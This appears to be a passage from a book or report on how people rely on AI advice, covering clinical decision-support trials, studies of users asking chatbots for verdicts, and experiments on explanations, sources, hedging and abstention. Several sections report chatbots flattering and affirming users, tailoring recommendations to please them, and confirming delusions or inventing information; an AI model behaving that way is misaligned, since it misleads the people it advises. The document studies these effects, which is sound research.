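An assistant doesn't have to give its opinion on every case. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried two other arrangements with a tool called AI Consult. In the first version, the tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that they asked in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. People ask such a tool for advice when they are unsure, so it is least likely to help a clinician who is confident and wrong.

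Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that the tool checks the clinician's notes at set points in the visit, such as after she records the patient's history and examination. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

When an assistant answers first, it affects every decision, including those a person would have got right alone. An alert comes after the clinician has written something down, and only when the software has found a possible mistake. This should reduce errors of commission, but other errors become more likely. If the software misses a mistake, the clinician may take the green light as approval and miss it too, which is an error of omission. If too many alerts are false, she will learn to ignore them.

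False alerts are a serious risk even with a fairly accurate assistant. If the insurance counsellor from the earlier example had an assistant that was right about 80 drugs in 100 and alerted her whenever they disagreed, she would see at least 38 alerts per 100 drugs. Only the assistant would be right in 24 of these cases, and only she would be right in 14. Such an assistant has to limit its alerts to cases where its confidence is fairly high or the possible mistake is serious.

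### What clinicians did with the alerts

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the background version with real patients at 16 Penda clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Because they randomised clinicians rather than patients, nobody had to switch the tool on and off between visits.

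A panel of experienced family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

Clinicians received 42 pieces of bad advice, so over-reliance could explain at most 42 of the 716 unjustified responses. Most of the others look like under-reliance. Clinicians may have had good reasons for some of these that never reached the patient's record, but probably not for hundreds. So in this trial, where clinicians were responsible for real patients, their usual mistake was ignoring good advice. This may be because responsibility makes people protective of their own judgement, or because alerts are easy to dismiss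 in an 11-minute visit, but the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What happened to care and to patients

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. When clinicians had it, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The higher ratings may partly reflect better writing, because the tool let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, though the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents them as an improvement in decisions.

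Several measures of what the clinicians did, including correct use of antibiotics and diagnosis of high blood pressure, showed no clear difference. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having received the wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

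The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The adjusted result is the better guide, and it corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

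Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the study. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, and the rates were similar in both groups. This is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

Better records may have done little for patients because many primary care illnesses clear up on their own. Penda's clinics also already gave clinicians regular audits and feedback, so the tool had less to improve. Clinics with lower standards might gain more, but only if their staff acted on the alerts.

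### What to ask of a trial

Reviews published in 2026 do not settle how much language models help clinicians. In two that Bokov and colleagues summarise, clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The reviewers also saw a substantial risk of bias, partly because studies with disappointing results may go unpublished. One of the two reviews, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), calls the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. An average from the literature may therefore not apply to a particular product, so a buyer has reason to look closely at any trial the seller presents.

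The most important feature of a test is whether its cases are real. Written cases can show how an assistant affects reasoning when people have time and all the facts, but not whether busy staff will open it or whether patients will be better off. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions aloud while doctors questioned a simulated patient. That is closer to a real visit than a written case is, but it still doesn't measure outcomes for real patients.

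A buyer also needs to know whether the assistant's errors in a trial occurred naturally or were planted by the researchers. Trials with natural errors measure the overall benefit at the product's current accuracy, while trials with planted errors measure how people cope when it fails. Some trials have hardly any errors of either kind. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 121 clinicians judged cases of sore throat with AI advice that the researchers intended to be correct. That trial showed a benefit, but its results can't be used to predict the effect of wrong advice.

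A buyer can see what limits a professional working with an AI by checking how the AI scores on its own. In Goh's diagnostic trial, the AI alone scored far higher than the doctors who used it, so a more accurate model would probably have helped less than a better way of working with it. If the AI alone had scored 76%, the same as those doctors, the model would have been what needed improving. Knowing what the comparison group used is just as useful. In the lung cancer study, doctors with the searchable reference got about 60% of the benefit of the assistant, so a buyer who compared the assistant only with unaided doctors would overestimate what it adds.

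In medicine, as elsewhere, a high acceptance rate is not good evidence of quality. The same 2026 review describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose one of the AI's suggested diagnoses 84.2% of the time, but they had seen the suggestions before they chose.

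## Judging advice on personal questions that have no answer key

The medical trials could score doctors because experts had agreed in advance on what a good answer contained. Suppose the retiree asks her assistant whether to sell her house and move near her daughter. She can check parts of the reply, such as the likely sale price or whether her health plan covers the new area. But nobody can mark the recommendation itself right or wrong, so there is no error rate to calculate.

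She can still rely on the assistant too much by handing it a decision it isn't fit to make. Finding out whether she has done so takes other evidence.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

| Question | How to find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the advice change her choice? | Compare her with similar people who got no advice | The change may be for the better |
| Does the choice fit her own values? | Ask what matters to her beforehand, then compare | She may describe her values badly, or have good reason to revise them |
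| Does she regret it? | Ask her months later | Regret depends partly on luck, and she never sees how the alternative would have turned out |
| Did she ask for a verdict or for help in thinking? | Read her messages | They do not show what she did with the answer |

Any one of these can mislead. Suppose the retiree leaned towards moving and said that seeing her grandchildren mattered most. If the assistant dwells on the cost and she stays, her choice has changed and fits her values less well. But if she leaned towards staying only because she didn't realise she could rent out her house, the same amount of influence might help her. And if she always meant to move but asks the assistant for a verdict and follows its advice to move, she has handed over the decision even though the outcome is the same.

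The "thought partner" proposal aims to bring people nearer to what they would choose on reflection. Judging advice by how well it fits her values comes closest to that aim. Fit is also the hardest criterion to test, and none of the studies below measured it directly.

### Asking for a verdict

People's messages are the easiest evidence to collect. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal requests by whether the user hands the judgement over to the model. In an "oracle request", the user treats the model as an authority on a question that depends on the user's own values or circumstances. The table applies the paper's categories to the retiree's move.

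| Task | Oracle request | Request for help in thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | "Does my daughter really want me nearby?" | "What are a few ways to read her message?" |
| Judging what is right | "Would it be selfish to move?" | "How might each of my children see it?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I sell the house?" | "What could I do besides selling?" |
| Writing | "Write to my son and tell him I'm moving." | "Make my letter to him shorter." |

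The researchers had a language model sort messages into these eight categories, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human annotators. They used it to classify about 68,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. More than 90% of prompts were oracle requests when people wanted to understand someone or judge what was right, compared with about half when they were choosing what to do or writing something.

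Some oracle requests are not serious, such as "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" or a request for a text to cancel an appointment. People may also type "Should I?" because it is short, and then weigh the reply carefully. A high share of oracle requests therefore shows how people phrase questions, but it is only weak evidence of how they decide.

To see how habits change, Cheng and colleagues collected donated chat histories from 52 people, totaling 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily. The data cannot show how much of the rise came from users becoming more willing to defer and how much from changes in the models or in who was using them.

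Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their own most common kind of request. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision as the fourth most common, but it was the most common in their logs. They ranked asking for competing considerations second, but it was second to last in the logs.

After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 donors said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 said about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. The analysis may have influenced some of the 23, because it contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of choosing the first.

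### Does the adviser invite the question?

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a real decision they were facing, about work or a relationship. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others talked to a language model they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human.

Part of that difference may come from how the partner wrote, since a model playing a person replies differently from a model acting as an assistant. Asking somebody else to decide is common, and people seem to do it more with AI. Of those talking to the supposed human, 51% made at least one oracle request, compared with 65% of those talking to the AI.

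The way an assistant replies may matter too, because chatbots that take a side, whichever side it is, seem to invite people to ask for more verdicts. The researchers analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 people who had used one of three chatbots for three weeks in an earlier trial. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that affirmed its users, 5.5% to one that challenged them, and 4.4% to a balanced one. Flattery cannot be the whole cause, because the challenging chatbot had a similar effect.

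Oracle requests to both chatbots rose over the three weeks. The paper reports that only the rise for the affirming chatbot was statistically significant, but the difference between the two trends could easily be chance.

### A sycophantic adviser that narrowed differences

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether an assistant that sides with its user pushes her further the way she was already leaning. They gave 1,510 people decisions drawn from 30 problems, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, and what to pay for two bags of coffee. Most of the choices affected participants' pay.

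Each person faced ten of the problems and said at the start which way they were leaning. They then decided some problems alone and others after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The model was either the ordinary version or one with an added instruction to make the person feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered people on all 30 problems. Yet the people who used it moved away from their leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a high answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart from those who leaned towards a low one. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

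In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap because it still told people things they had overlooked. That seems right, since more than a third of what it raised went against their leaning. The ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer.

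A smaller gap is harder to interpret on problems without a correct answer. The researchers count people's increased certainty that they had chosen well as a sign of better decisions, but this is weak evidence, since in the puzzle experiments access to an unreliable chatbot also made people more confident. In this experiment, the more flattering version raised certainty more than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have improved accuracy less.

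The chat may instead have moved people with unusual preferences towards the middle. Someone who cares deeply about strangers might have good reason to send all $3, and an adviser who persuades her to send half may not have helped her. The researchers recorded which way people were leaning but not why, so they cannot tell whether the chat corrected an oversight or weakened a preference.

Sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is at stake. The evidence includes an experiment that Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and others published in *Science* in 2026, in which people talked to an AI about a past quarrel. Those whose AI took their side were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI was told not to take their side. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether talking to an ordinary assistant is worse than thinking alone.

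### Higher ratings, similar donations

A flattering adviser could easily supply excuses for giving less to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included those who acted as advisers.

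One group rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than a separate group rated the human advisers, so nobody compared the two kinds of advice side by side. The AI's advice also looked like more effort, averaging 525 words per conversation against 65 for the humans. The AI was more sycophantic too, affirming what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This comparison is fairer than some earlier ones, which took the human advice from Reddit, where people expect an argument.

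| Adviser | Average donation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the advice may still have had an effect. A rough calculation from the ranges in the table suggests that talking to the AI could have done anything from lowering the average donation by £10 to raising it by £1. A £10 drop would be a third of what people gave without advice.

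When the researchers asked the AI directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tests. When it named a figure in conversation, however, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to the person it was talking to. A buyer who wants to know what an assistant will advise should test it in full conversations, because its answer to a direct question may be very different.

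Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. The main results were the same among those who believed it.

### Following advice after the conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with 2,302 UK residents to find out what people do with AI advice on their own lives (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies.

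Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. The hobby group's answers suggest that people readily act on casual suggestions, or at least say they have. The 16-point difference is therefore a better guide to what the advice sessions added than the 75.6%.

Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. People reported following advice that would be costly or hard to reverse about as often as other advice. When the model had personal details about the user, 77.7% said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it had none.

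People who follow advice may still be judging it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with bad reasons. The paper treats this as evidence against blind obedience, but judging advice by its reasons offers less protection when poor advice has a persuasive justification.

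Luettgau and colleagues found that talking about a problem lowered people's well-being for a while, but by the follow-up, those who got advice and those who talked about hobbies no longer differed. A much larger effect from one 20-minute conversation would be surprising, because well-being is a broad measure and changing jobs may take longer than three weeks to benefit someone. The result does not support the idea that such advice makes people happier, but it is not evidence that the advice was bad. The researchers found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the model's replies, and had software block it before anyone saw it.

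### Signs of regret in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments on a few thousand people will miss rare harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from the University of Toronto, another research group and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill she doesn't need, or deferring to somebody whose advice serves her well, is not disempowering under this definition.

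The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude rate this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, Claude also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the person expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Kind | What counts as severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
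|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low partly because about 40% of Claude conversations are about programming, which carries little of this risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those on health. This potential was also more common when the user was in distress, strongly attached to the assistant or inclined to treat it as an authority.

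In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that people let an AI do something they would rather have done themselves. The 0.018% in the table comes to about 270 conversations.

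The true number is probably higher, because people who regret sending a message may never tell the assistant, and people whose values have shifted without their noticing can't report it. The researchers may therefore have found no distorted value judgements only because these don't show up in logs. They also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow people over time, and they had no comparison group to show what people would have done without Claude. However, people may regret a message only because it had a bad outcome, and they might have written a worse one themselves.

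The ratings are also uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating counts as close enough to a human's "mild".

### Why approval cannot stand in for regret

Companies usually use ratings to check whether people are happy with their advice. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this kind of problem is built into the usual way of training models, which rewards replies that people like at the time, whether or not they are good for them later.

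The evidence on what people like is less one-sided than that argument suggests. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so people may like some agreement but tire of more.

Which reply people say they prefer also depends on the question they are asked. Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies, one that gave a verdict and one that left more of the judgement to the user. People preferred the verdict, but chose the other reply when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. A company could honestly report either result as what its users want, so it should say which question it asked.

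### Why influence looks large in some studies and absent in others

Three-quarters of the people in the UK trial said they had followed an AI's advice, while in the donation experiment the advice made no detectable difference. Both results can be true because a sycophantic assistant often recommends what its user was already going to do, and the user can then truthfully report following advice that changed nothing.

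Averages can also hide a chatbot's influence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned high by 0.11 standard deviations and raised those of people who leaned low by 0.10. If the two groups are about the same size, these changes almost cancel out, and the average choice barely moves. The main comparison in the donation experiment used only averages, so it could have missed an effect like this. Maier and colleagues asked for a first figure only from people who were about to get advice, so their data cannot show whether the AI made donations more similar than they would have been without advice.

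The measured effect of sycophancy also depends on the comparison group. The gap between people's choices was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more flattering chatbot than with the ordinary one, but about as wide as it was with no chatbot. So a study that compares two chatbots, like the one on quarrels, can find a clear effect of sycophancy even where using the flattering one is no worse than deciding alone.

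Experiments also differ from ordinary use in who asks for advice and what they ask about. Experimenters choose the problem, keep the conversation short and, for ethical reasons, avoid people in crisis. The worst patterns in the Claude data often developed over 30 or more exchanges with users who kept coming back. If severe distortion of beliefs were as common in Conlon and Schwardmann's 10,000 or so chats as it was in Claude's, only about eight would contain it, too few to affect an average. People who seek out an assistant may also respond differently from people a researcher assigns to one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, appears from its title to make that contrast its main conclusion.

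The first two explanations probably account for most of the disagreement when ordinary users bring ordinary problems. Assistants tend to agree with people, who then do roughly what they would have done anyway, though they move somewhat towards the middle. This is mildly reassuring about the typical conversation, but it is little evidence of what happens to a lonely or distressed person who consults an assistant every day.

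A better study would start with real decisions that people are facing. The researchers would ask all participants what they are inclined to do and what matters most to them, then randomly assign half of them an ordinary assistant and leave the rest to decide without one. Several months later, the researchers would ask both groups what they did, how well it fits what they said at the start, and whether they would choose it again. An employer or bank that offers such an assistant could run a small version of this study during a staged launch, while some staff or customers still lack access.

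## Choosing what to show with the advice: explanations, sources and uncertainty

An assistant that recommends a plan to the retiree can give reasons, link to the insurer's documents or state how confident it is. It can also decline to answer, or ask her questions first. Designers add these features partly to help users notice when the advice is wrong. Most experiments on them used questions with a known answer, so the results can show whether users noticed wrong advice.

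### Explanations and agreement

The argument for explanations is that people who can see an AI's reasoning can spot its mistakes. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone got 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them spot mistakes.

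Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

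On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to total scores on the other tasks either.

Those totals combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. In both cases, people had become more likely to agree with the AI. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their scores did not improve, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

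The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. An insurance counsellor who knows the drug lists well might also notice the AI's mistakes and learn to rely on it less, but the retiree probably could not.

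*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that a language model's explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The retiree could find every reason convincing and still not know why the assistant picked that plan.

### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because they save people too little work. Checking a written explanation of a passage, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage. In their model, people weigh the effort of working through a problem against the value of a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when the effort is too great. This resembles the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile,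 except that people make it intuitively.

Five experiments tested the model with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, an AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

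To illustrate the model, suppose a participant will spend up to 30 seconds on a maze, and would rather risk the AI being wrong than spend longer.

| Maze | What she sees | Quickest way to be sure | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Suggested exit only | Solve it (5 seconds) | Solves it |
| Small | Exit and highlighted route | Trace the route (4 seconds) | Traces it |
| Large | Suggested exit only | Solve it (120 seconds) | Accepts the exit |
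| Large | Exit and highlighted route | Trace the route (20 seconds) | Traces it |
| Large | Exit and written directions | Follow the directions (60 seconds) | Accepts the exit |

The highlighted route doesn't affect over-reliance in the small maze, because she would have found the answer anyway. It reduces over-reliance in the large maze by bringing the effort below her limit. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", don't save enough effort to do this. If a right answer were worth more to her, her limit might rise to 150 seconds, and she would then catch the AI's mistakes in every row.

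The results mostly fit the model. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted routes made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. In later experiments, over-reliance fell when explanations were easier to follow and when right answers earned more money. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected the routes to help in mazes of 25 by 25, and found no difference there. The model predicts the direction of the effect but not how much effort an explanation has to save.

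A route through a wall is also an unusually easy mistake to see. The closest the retiree could get to such an easy check would be a quotation from the insurer's drug list, which she could compare with her prescription in a few seconds. A paragraph about why the plan is "excellent value for people with heart conditions" gives her nothing to check.

Clinicians do not always notice a faulty explanation either. In a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, they got 73% right. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

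The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The images were quick to look at, but clinicians had to understand and question them to notice when the model had relied on something irrelevant.

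### Two assessments that agree

Another option is to show the separate judgements that went into the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people decided whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Other groups also saw a written explanation, two separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one on the specifications), or both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

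The study measured appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions. It was 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% for those who saw everything. The AI was right about 75% of the cars, so the rise breaks down as follows:

| | Overall verdict only | With explanations and separate verdicts | Effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% | 0.75 × 9.6 = +7.2 points |
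| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% | 0.25 × −8.4 = −2.1 points |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |

All of the improvement came from people following the AI more often. They caught a smaller share of its mistakes, though that drop on its own could be chance. Their scores still rose because the AI was usually right. If it had been right about fewer than 47% of the cars, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score. Even the best group scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting every verdict, so these participants had reason to follow the AI more.

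Seeing the two verdicts separately changed people's behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. People then rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the agreement. They seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts matched.

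An insurance assistant that shows one tick for cost and another for coverage could reassure the retiree in the same way. The study suggests showing separate verdicts only when they conflict. Nobody has tested this, and it would help only if the assistant is wrong more often when its verdicts conflict.

### Sources and who opens them

A source should work like the highlighted route, by giving people a way to check an answer that is easier than finding it themselves. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbot errors, reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. It also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources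 or when its explanation contained noticeable inconsistencies.

Blanchard and colleagues think that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. An inconsistency within the answer is even easier to check because the reader can see it without leaving the page, so software that edits out inconsistencies may remove a useful warning.

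A source can help directly only if somebody opens it. In Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, and every main paragraph of its answers had a button that showed the sources. People opened at least one source for 37% of the answers from a version that asked questions before answering and 46% of those from a version that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were told to evaluate the answers, so people may well open fewer sources outside a study.

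People can open a source and still miss an error. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people an answer that linked to its sources but included a claim those sources contradicted. Only one person identified the mistake. With so few participants, the exact rate is very uncertain.

Whether someone checks a chatbot's answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could also use the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, mattered more to whether they checked than anything about the answers. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone.

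Participants who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose how to check, and those who chose a second AI may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that a second AI is the better tool.

A source link will therefore be most useful to people who are already inclined to check. For everyone else, the cost-benefit model suggests putting the evidence where they will see it anyway. An assistant that claims a drug is in tier 3 could show the matching line of the insurer's list beside the claim, so that the retiree does not have to search a long document for it. She would still need to know that the quotation was genuine, so the software could copy it directly from the document instead of having the model write it out.

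### Hedged wording and the confidence gap

Statements of uncertainty should direct people's limited attention to the answers that most need checking. In an experiment published in 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions. Some could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, and some of those answers began with a hedge. When the hedge was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but"), people agreed with the AI less often and gave more accurate answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

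Hedging reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. Participants could also search the web, and Yazan and colleagues report that doing so made them more accurate. But people with access to the AI did worse overall and checked other sources less than people without it.

A hedge is useful only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. A hedge on every answer is a general warning, and Blanchard and colleagues find weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one of the studies they review, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the standard notice that it "can make mistakes" as without it. In another study, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The retiree would probably learn more from "I am often wrong about which doctors are in a plan's network" than from a reminder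 to verify important information.

Ordinary AI prose tends to convey too much confidence. In a 2025 paper, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability that a language model assigned to its own answer with how likely readers thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. Readers generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

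The researchers then reworded the explanations to express low, medium or high certainty, matching the model's probability. This narrowed the gap and helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It suggests that a model's probabilities can contain useful information about its reliability that its usual wording leaves out.

Steyvers and colleagues used questions with short answers, for which a single probability makes sense. But a comparison of insurance plans may contain 30 separate claims, and the assistant may be sure of the premiums but not of which doctors each plan covers. One solution is to colour the doubtful words. Blanchard and colleagues report that such highlighting changes what people do, but they doubt that companies will readily add it to their products.

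The underlying probability can also be wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that their review-sorting model's raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it was right, and had to adjust them before showing them to anyone. Even a well-calibrated assistant will sometimes be confident and wrong. If it hedges on 15 of its 20 mistakes, users may not check the other five because they came without a hedge.

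### Declining to answer

When an assistant is very unsure, it may do best to give no answer. For the insurance counsellor, the break-even accuracy was 55%, so the assistant should abstain on any drug for which its chance of being right is below 55%.

Suppose it abstains on 15 drugs in 100, and would have been wrong about 10 of them. If she gets her usual 70% of those 15 right from memory, her expected score rises from 84 to about 86. If it abstained on 15 drugs at random, her score would fall to about 82, because she would mostly be losing good advice.

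If an assistant sometimes abstains, people might also treat the rest of its advice differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as picking a credit card. The researchers told one group that the assistant would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and this group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The other group got advice every time. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

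| Participants | Switched, assistant always advised | Switched, assistant sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to take advice. Everyone else became less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. People's responses depended on how skilled they believed they were, not on how accurate they actually were.

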